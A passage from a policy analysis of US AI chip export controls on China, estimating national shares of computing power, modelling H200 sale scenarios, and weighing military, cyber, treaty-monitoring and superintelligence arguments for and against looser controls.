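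Missing clusters distort national shares only if researchers miss a larger proportion in some countries than in others, and China is more secretive about its computing infrastructure. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures in this dataset as lower bounds for that reason. If the dataset included 15% of American clusters but only 10% of Chinese ones, for example, China's real share would be larger than its share in the dataset.

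In October 2026, Epoch AI published a better estimate. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so researchers can use customs records to track where they go, then add the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimated American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them were slower models.

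China's lower share in the newer estimate doesn't prove that its share fell after May 2025, because the two methods count different things. Customs records can also mislead if a smuggler mislabels a server or ships it through another country.

A chip's location also doesn't show who owns or uses it. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses computing power that a location-based estimate assigns to Malaysia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns such chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for Chinese buyers. Chinese developers therefore have access to more computing power than estimates based on either location or ownership indicate.

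The choice of unit matters, too, because H100-equivalents leave out memory speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but reads its memory quickly, so China's share of the capacity to run models is probably higher than its 10% share of raw computing power.

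### Horinger and Colossus 2

The largest data centers also differ widely in size. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the researchers estimated what was inside the data center. They used the size and number of cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat each building could get rid of, and so how much power its computers could draw. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, and water vapor and the blur of moving fans suggested that three of the four were running. The researchers then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips would have filled the racks.

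Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The 7% figure compares two sites rather than the countries' total computing power. China could have more computing power than its largest sites suggest if it spread its chips over many smaller ones, though spreading them out would make it harder to train a single large model.

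Electricity isn't limiting Horinger's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's computers draw 170 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that would run 85,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which would have more than two and a half times the site's present computing power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about 74% in a year and a half, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The world's total computing power has been growing much faster.

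### Ten buyers with 100,000 H200s each

In 2026, the US government approved about ten Chinese buyers for the H200, reportedly for up to 100,000 chips each. Few of those chips reached mainland China. If all of them had, they would have added about a million H100-equivalents of computing power, since the H200 has the same processor as the H100.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If 72% were in the United States, the American stock was about 14.4 million. The million H200s would therefore increase China's stock by half and equal about 7% of the American stock.

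The H200s would also be a large addition compared with what China gets in a normal year. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. They rate each chip at 0.76 H100-equivalents, for a total of about 690,000. Huawei's reported plan to make 600,000 chips in 2026 would add about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling might add another 500,000, judging by trade figures for Malaysia and Indonesia. The H200s could therefore come close to doubling the year's additions, before counting chips from Cambricon and other Chinese companies.

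Each buyer would also have more computing power than Huawei has at Horinger. Computing power would be more evenly divided between the United States and China, but within China it would go mainly to a few large internet companies.

The result depends heavily on which chips China gets and how many. The next table starts from a Chinese stock of 2 million and a world total of 20 million, and assumes nobody else loses chips.

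| Delivery to China | H100-equivalents | Increase in China's stock | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 7.5% | 11% |
| 200,000 H200s, about the most Beijing was expected to approve | 200,000 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 million H200s | 1 million | 50% | 14% |
| 1 million B200s, which Washington doesn't allow | 2.5 million | 125% | 20% |
| 3 million H200s | 3 million | 150% | 22% |

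The Council on Foreign Relations considered the case in the last row. It argued that 3 million H200s would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

China's existing stock is also uncertain. If smuggling was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and a million more would increase that by 62%. If it was at the top, China had about 2.9 million, and the increase would be 34%.

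Some of the H200s might also replace chips that Chinese companies would have obtained in other ways. If half of them replaced smuggled chips, China would gain only 500,000 chips. If companies bought H200s to replace computing power they rented in Malaysia, China's measured share would rise, even though its developers would have no more computing power than before.

Timing matters just as much. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 52 million by year-end. A million H200s would then raise China's share by just under two percentage points, compared with about four at the start of the year. By that measure, the H200 scenario would give China a large one-time gain that would fade quickly unless the sales continued.

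### Would other buyers get fewer chips?

Newly made H200s would compete with other chips for scarce parts, so supplying China could leave fewer chips for other buyers. The table does not account for this. In 2025 the main limits on AI chip production were packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not processor dies, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Demand is unlikely to fall soon. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

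Because the H200 is an older design, it uses scarce parts inefficiently. It needs six stacks of HBM, while a B200 needs eight but does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic. The 6 million stacks in a million H200s could instead go into 750,000 B200s, with the computing power of nearly 1.9 million H100s. If memory were the only limit on production, other buyers would lose almost twice as much computing power as China gained. If processor dies were the only limit, they would lose about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, because a B200 contains two large dies and an H200 only one.

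These losses would be small next to world production. Growth from 20 million to 52 million H100-equivalents in a year would add about 32 million, so a million is less than two weeks of output. But a small delay for the industry as a whole could still mean a long wait for a university or new company whose orders are filled last.

American rules would push most of the loss onto other countries, because exporters must certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. The next table shows how national shares change in the million-H200 scenario, depending on who loses chips. For simplicity, it assumes that other buyers lose one H100-equivalent for each one China gains.

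| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No H200 sales | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Nvidia makes extra chips for China | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| American buyers give up chips | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Buyers in other countries give up chips | 72% | 15% | 13% |

In the last case, the American share doesn't change, China catches up a little, and the rest of the world falls further behind both.

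### Should computing power be spread out or easy to oversee?

One reason to spread computing power more evenly is that it limits what any single government can do with AI. A country that holds most of the world's computing power can decide who uses the best models and on what terms. In June 2026, for example, an American directive led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. If several countries could train and run such models themselves, none of them could cut off the others so easily.

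This is a better argument for spreading chips widely than for selling them to China. Moving from one dominant country to two would give the American government a stronger rival, but it would do little for India or Brazil and might leave them with fewer chips. Chinese companies also answer to the Communist Party, so more computing power in China could increase the party's control over Chinese citizens.

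Others worry more about whether governments could stop dangerous AI development than about which country is ahead. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a concentrated supply chain would help governments do this, because inspectors can count new AI chips by watching a few factories. Barnett thinks tracking new chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

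Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would depend on this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that:

- bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitors those above 10²²;
- tracks new chips from the factory and locates existing ones;
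- allows groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If it runs at half that speed, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level, while 10,000 would need about a day. Together, these limits mean that a country that wanted to cheat would have to hide many chips or wait a long time.

But more efficient training methods would weaken the limits. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, 16 chips could do after three years what took more than 400 at the start.

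Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Readers who find that unlikely may not think the treaty is worth its costs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up some benefits of AI, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and end the American technological lead.

Both kinds of loosening could make such a treaty harder to enforce. Selling chips puts more of them in China, where foreign inspectors would have to find them. Selling chipmaking equipment helps SMIC and CXMT expand, so China could make more chips outside the reach of foreign governments. But keeping the controls also encourages a second supply chain, and a country that expects to lose access to chips has a reason to stockpile them.

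Inspection would still be possible with a second supply chain. As long as SMIC makes nearly all of China's AI chips, inspectors would have only a few more factories to watch. Needing Beijing's permission to enter them would be a bigger change. Today the United States and its allies can restrict China's supply of the best chips without Beijing's consent, but that gives China little reason to see the arrangement as a fair agreement. China might be more willing to accept limits that also applied to the United States if it had chips of its own to give up.

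The tools for checking compliance aren't ready, either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and found that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters, were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such tools would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034, and the supply chain may be less concentrated by then.

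In principle, governments could keep production in a few places and still share the chips more evenly. They would keep the controls on chipmaking equipment, allow sales of finished chips to more countries and require buyers to accept monitoring. Smaller countries with no chip industry might agree to this. China would probably refuse unless the United States accepted the same monitoring of its own data centers.

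## What are the security risks of looser controls?

The million H200s that Washington was ready to license would have increased China's computing power by about half. The chips would threaten American security if they gave China better AI, or more of it, and that AI helped its armed forces, spies or hackers do something they otherwise couldn't. There is good evidence that the Chinese military wants American chips, but much less evidence that it needs many of them.

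### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its tenders, and several groups have searched them for American chips. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific AI chip. Nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) traces a procurement network of 374 companies, including shell companies and commercial go-betweens.

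A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but the unit may not have received it. The records also start three years before the A100 needed a license, so some of the requests were for chips China could legally buy at the time. On the other hand, the most secret projects probably never appear in public tenders.

Researchers can document only tiny quantities. In its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. These buyers used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to the military and intelligence services. They often put the chips in large orders with many other products, so C4ADS probably missed some. Baptista (2026) reported in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records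 show* that a blacklisted university with deep military ties bought two H200s in October 2026, in the high-priced order mentioned earlier.

If the real number were a hundred times C4ADS's count, it would be 5,600 chips, less than 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A military unit that wants one server can probably get it however strict US controls are, so the greater security risk from looser controls would come through civilian companies' large clusters.

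Those companies and the military are hard to separate. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* summarizes a study of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, only 338 of which won more than one. BIS would struggle to keep a blacklist of such a large and changing group. *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes reporting that Nvidia's own network of Chinese partners has supplied organizations linked to the military.

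The Chinese military can also benefit from American chips without using them directly. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800s, as Jin and colleagues note, then published the models for anyone to use. One military tender sought a DeepSeek-enabled system to command clusters of unmanned vehicles, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. This is probably the clearest documented path from American chips to a Chinese military project. But nobody outside China knows whether the system works, and the military could have used a different open model. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at Chinese military institutions had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

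Nvidia told The Wire China that its commercial sales are no more of a threat than sales of "commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks." Huang has also argued that the Chinese military wouldn't rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. The tenders suggest that some units were willing to take that risk.

### Which uses need many chips?

Military uses of AI differ enormously in how much computing power they take:

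| Use | Chips needed | Likely effect of withholding advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing targets aboard a drone | One small chip | Almost none |
| Running an open model for planning or translation | One or a few servers | Almost none |
| Simulating nuclear or hypersonic weapons | From one server to a supercomputer | Less detailed simulations |
| Training a leading AI model | Tens of thousands for weeks or months | Delay |
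| Running huge numbers of AI agents | Grows with the number of agents | Fewer agents |

BIS cited nuclear weapons as one reason for the 2022 controls, but this reason is weak. American and Soviet engineers designed thermonuclear weapons with computers far slower than a single H100. Faster machines let designers simulate weapons in more detail, which is useful to a country that no longer tests them, but China already has supercomputers that can run these simulations.

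Cyberattacks are a better reason to worry about looser controls. In November 2025, the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. The AI did most of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The group needed no advanced chips of its own because it used Claude over the internet. But this meant Anthropic could detect the group and ban its accounts, which it couldn't have done if the hackers had run a comparable model on chips in China.

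The Chinese military is also preparing its own people for this kind of conflict. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui Province for a cyber range, a simulated network where hackers and defenders can practice. Again, the notice shows interest but not how many chips the unit needs.

### What a lab gives up when it has few chips

People often cite DeepSeek as evidence that good engineers can make up for a lack of chips. The company reported that the final training run for its V3 model, in 2024, used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, which greatly reduces the computation required.

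The $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their training methods were less efficient, which doubled the requirement, and their use of data was less efficient, which doubled it again. DeepSeek has since narrowed those gaps. But a lab that gets twice as much out of each chip also gains twice as much from each chip it buys, so efficiency doesn't make imports less valuable.

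American labs have become more efficient too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the most capable models at the time. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

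An H100 or H200 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the 100,000 H200s that Washington allowed each approved buyer could do 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Chinese companies already have enough chips for a run of that size, so the controls can't prevent one.

Export controls limit how many ideas a lab can test before the final training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative budget for an AI company in which research on new capabilities takes 64% of the computing power and serving customers takes 19%. Kaplan's two statements are consistent if better algorithms come mostly from experiments, because experiments need chips.

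Small experiments aren't always enough, either. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A lab with only enough computing power for the small test might discard the idea.

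Some AI progress is easier to copy because anyone, including Chinese labs, can download it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But the leading companies now keep their best methods and data secret, so these results probably understate what a lab has to work out for itself.

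### Why do AI agents need chips?

AI models need chips to run as well as to train. An AI agent, which works through a long task with little supervision, needs a lot of chip time because it writes out its reasoning, uses software tools and reads the results, often for hours. If one chip can run 20 agents at once, 100,000 chips can run 2 million. A country with a tenth as many chips could run a tenth as many agents, even if it had stolen the best model.

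In a cyberattack, the number of AI agents could matter more than how good each one is. Ten thousand agents can search ten thousand programs for flaws at the same time. Each added agent would help less as agents started to find the same flaws, and defenders could use agents too. But an attacker with more agents should generally find usable flaws sooner.

Chips like the H20 train models slowly, but they run finished models well, which is what intelligence agencies need if they want to read millions of intercepted messages. Slow training is therefore a weaker reason to treat these chips as safe to sell.

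Even chips that a Chinese company buys to run shopping assistants could speed up its AI research by freeing other chips for it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

AI agents now do some of that research too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how labor and chips combine:

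**Pace of software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45**

The labor can be human or AI. The next table applies the formula to the United States and China, using their shares of computing power from the previous section's million-H200 scenario. It assumes both countries devote the same fraction of their chips to research. The first results column is for equal numbers of human researchers. The second is for a case where AI agents do all the work and the number of agents depends on the number of chips.

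| Share of world computing power | China's pace with equal human labor | China's pace if agents do all the research |
|---|---|---|
| China 10%, United States 72% | 41% of the American pace | 14% |
| China 14%, United States 69% | 49% | 20% |

The more research AI does, the more a shortage of chips slows a country down. Nvidia's H200 chips would help China in both cases, but it would still be far behind.

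METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli applies the formula and puts the figure below 50%, because the company would also have given its researchers more chips. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

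### How far behind are Chinese models?

China hasn't fallen further behind every year, although the formula predicts that it should. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind late in the year. If the gap stays roughly the same, Chinese labs must be improving about as fast as American ones.

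Chinese labs probably stay close behind American labs mainly by imitating them. They can read published research, hire people who know how American labs work, and train their models on the answers of American models. These methods would help them much less if they tried to take the lead.

Some estimates understate the gap between the best American and Chinese models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall from 9% to 2% in 13 months, based on a Stanford report's comparison of the models' scores. But a 2% difference in scores can hide a large difference in what models can do on long, difficult tasks. Estimates of the gap in months are easier to interpret, but they cover only released models, and the leading American labs use stronger ones internally.

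The falling cost of running AI helps explain why the controls delay China rather than stop it. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. At that pace, a country that can spend only a tenth as much on computing as another could run the same amount of AI at a given level about nine months after it. Costs for newer and harder tasks may fall more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

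A nine-month delay could decide a short war or a race to find flaws in important software. It would matter much less for a weapon that takes ten years to develop and deploy.

### Sullivan, Amodei and the superintelligence question

Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the 2022 controls, told The Wire China that the most advanced AI would give its owner a military and intelligence edge, and that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation." When President Trump approved H200 sales, Sullivan called the decision "nuts." Liza Tobin, a former China director on the National Security Council, objected more specifically to the earlier H20 decision, saying that sales help China get through its present shortage while it works toward self-reliance. Her argument fits the displacement model described earlier.

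Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Amodei argued that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might then pull ahead militarily by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might gain a lead that AI itself would help them extend. A year later Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would profit if they had fewer chips, much as Nvidia profits from looser controls.

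Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI chips because the weapons have no civilian use, whereas Chinese companies use most of their AI chips for ordinary business. The rest of the security argument against looser controls depends largely on how fast AI improves.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) agrees that this is the central issue but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI has reached a plateau, with modest gains on selected tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. If the big models are becoming commodities, it reasons, a short lead isn't worth much, and the controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. It adds that the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model, which is good at coding, entirely with Chinese chips.

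The claim of a plateau has not held up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The main evidence from 2026 is about pretraining, the first stage of training, which Brookings thought had plateaued. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' error (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. At the new rate, six months bring more improvement than the previous three years did.

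This is one company's data on one kind of text, and a smaller prediction error doesn't always bring a matching gain in useful abilities. But other evidence is consistent with it. In November, METR's researchers reported rapid gains in the skills that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). That month, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it.

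This removes the main reason Brookings gave for loosening, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. It also makes a lead of a given length more valuable, because seven months at twice the speed cover as much progress as 14 months used to.

Brookings makes a stronger case about imitation. It reports that Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that Washington should tighten controls at every layer of the supply chain "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable, other countries can't copy it quickly, and China is racing toward it. The record so far doesn't support the second condition, since Chinese labs have matched most American advances within a year. Amodei's argument can still hold, because even a short lead could grow if AI speeds up its own development. But nobody has yet seen a lead between countries grow this way.

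The GLM-5 example is weaker evidence. It shows that Chinese chips can train a good model, but China values American chips because its own are in short supply. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that Chinese processors still lag behind American ones and that the Chinese military wants Nvidia's chips for AI weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

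### The risks of tight controls

Tight controls also carry security risks. China responded to earlier controls by restricting rare earths and other metals that American weapons makers need, and it could do so again. As discussed earlier, shutting China out of advanced AI could also give it less reason to hold off on moving against Taiwan.

Washington could also end up knowing less about what Chinese labs are doing. When these labs use Nvidia's hardware and software, American engineers hear about their problems, and companies that rent out chips can monitor them. A lab that trains on Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia reveals much less. If American officials can't tell how capable Chinese systems are, they may overreact to a rumor or miss a real danger.

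The controls may have made Chinese AI models more open. Jin and colleagues associate the controls with China's shift toward open models, which developers can adapt without depending on foreign companies. American researchers can download these models and test them for dangerous abilities, which they can't do with a secret Chinese system, but criminals and other governments can download them too. Beijing's draft controls on AI exports could make Chinese labs less open.

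A larger lead could also make AI development safer, if American companies used the extra time. Larsen and Dean estimate that cutting research on new capabilities to 15% of AI companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. American companies would find it easier to accept such a limit if their Chinese competitors were well behind. Abiri doubts that leads last long enough to justify giving up safety rules to get them, but chip controls slow the competitor without requiring American companies to drop any precautions. However, the controls also give Chinese labs a reason to spend their scarce chips on catching up instead of on safety tests, and an accident with a Chinese system could hurt Americans too.
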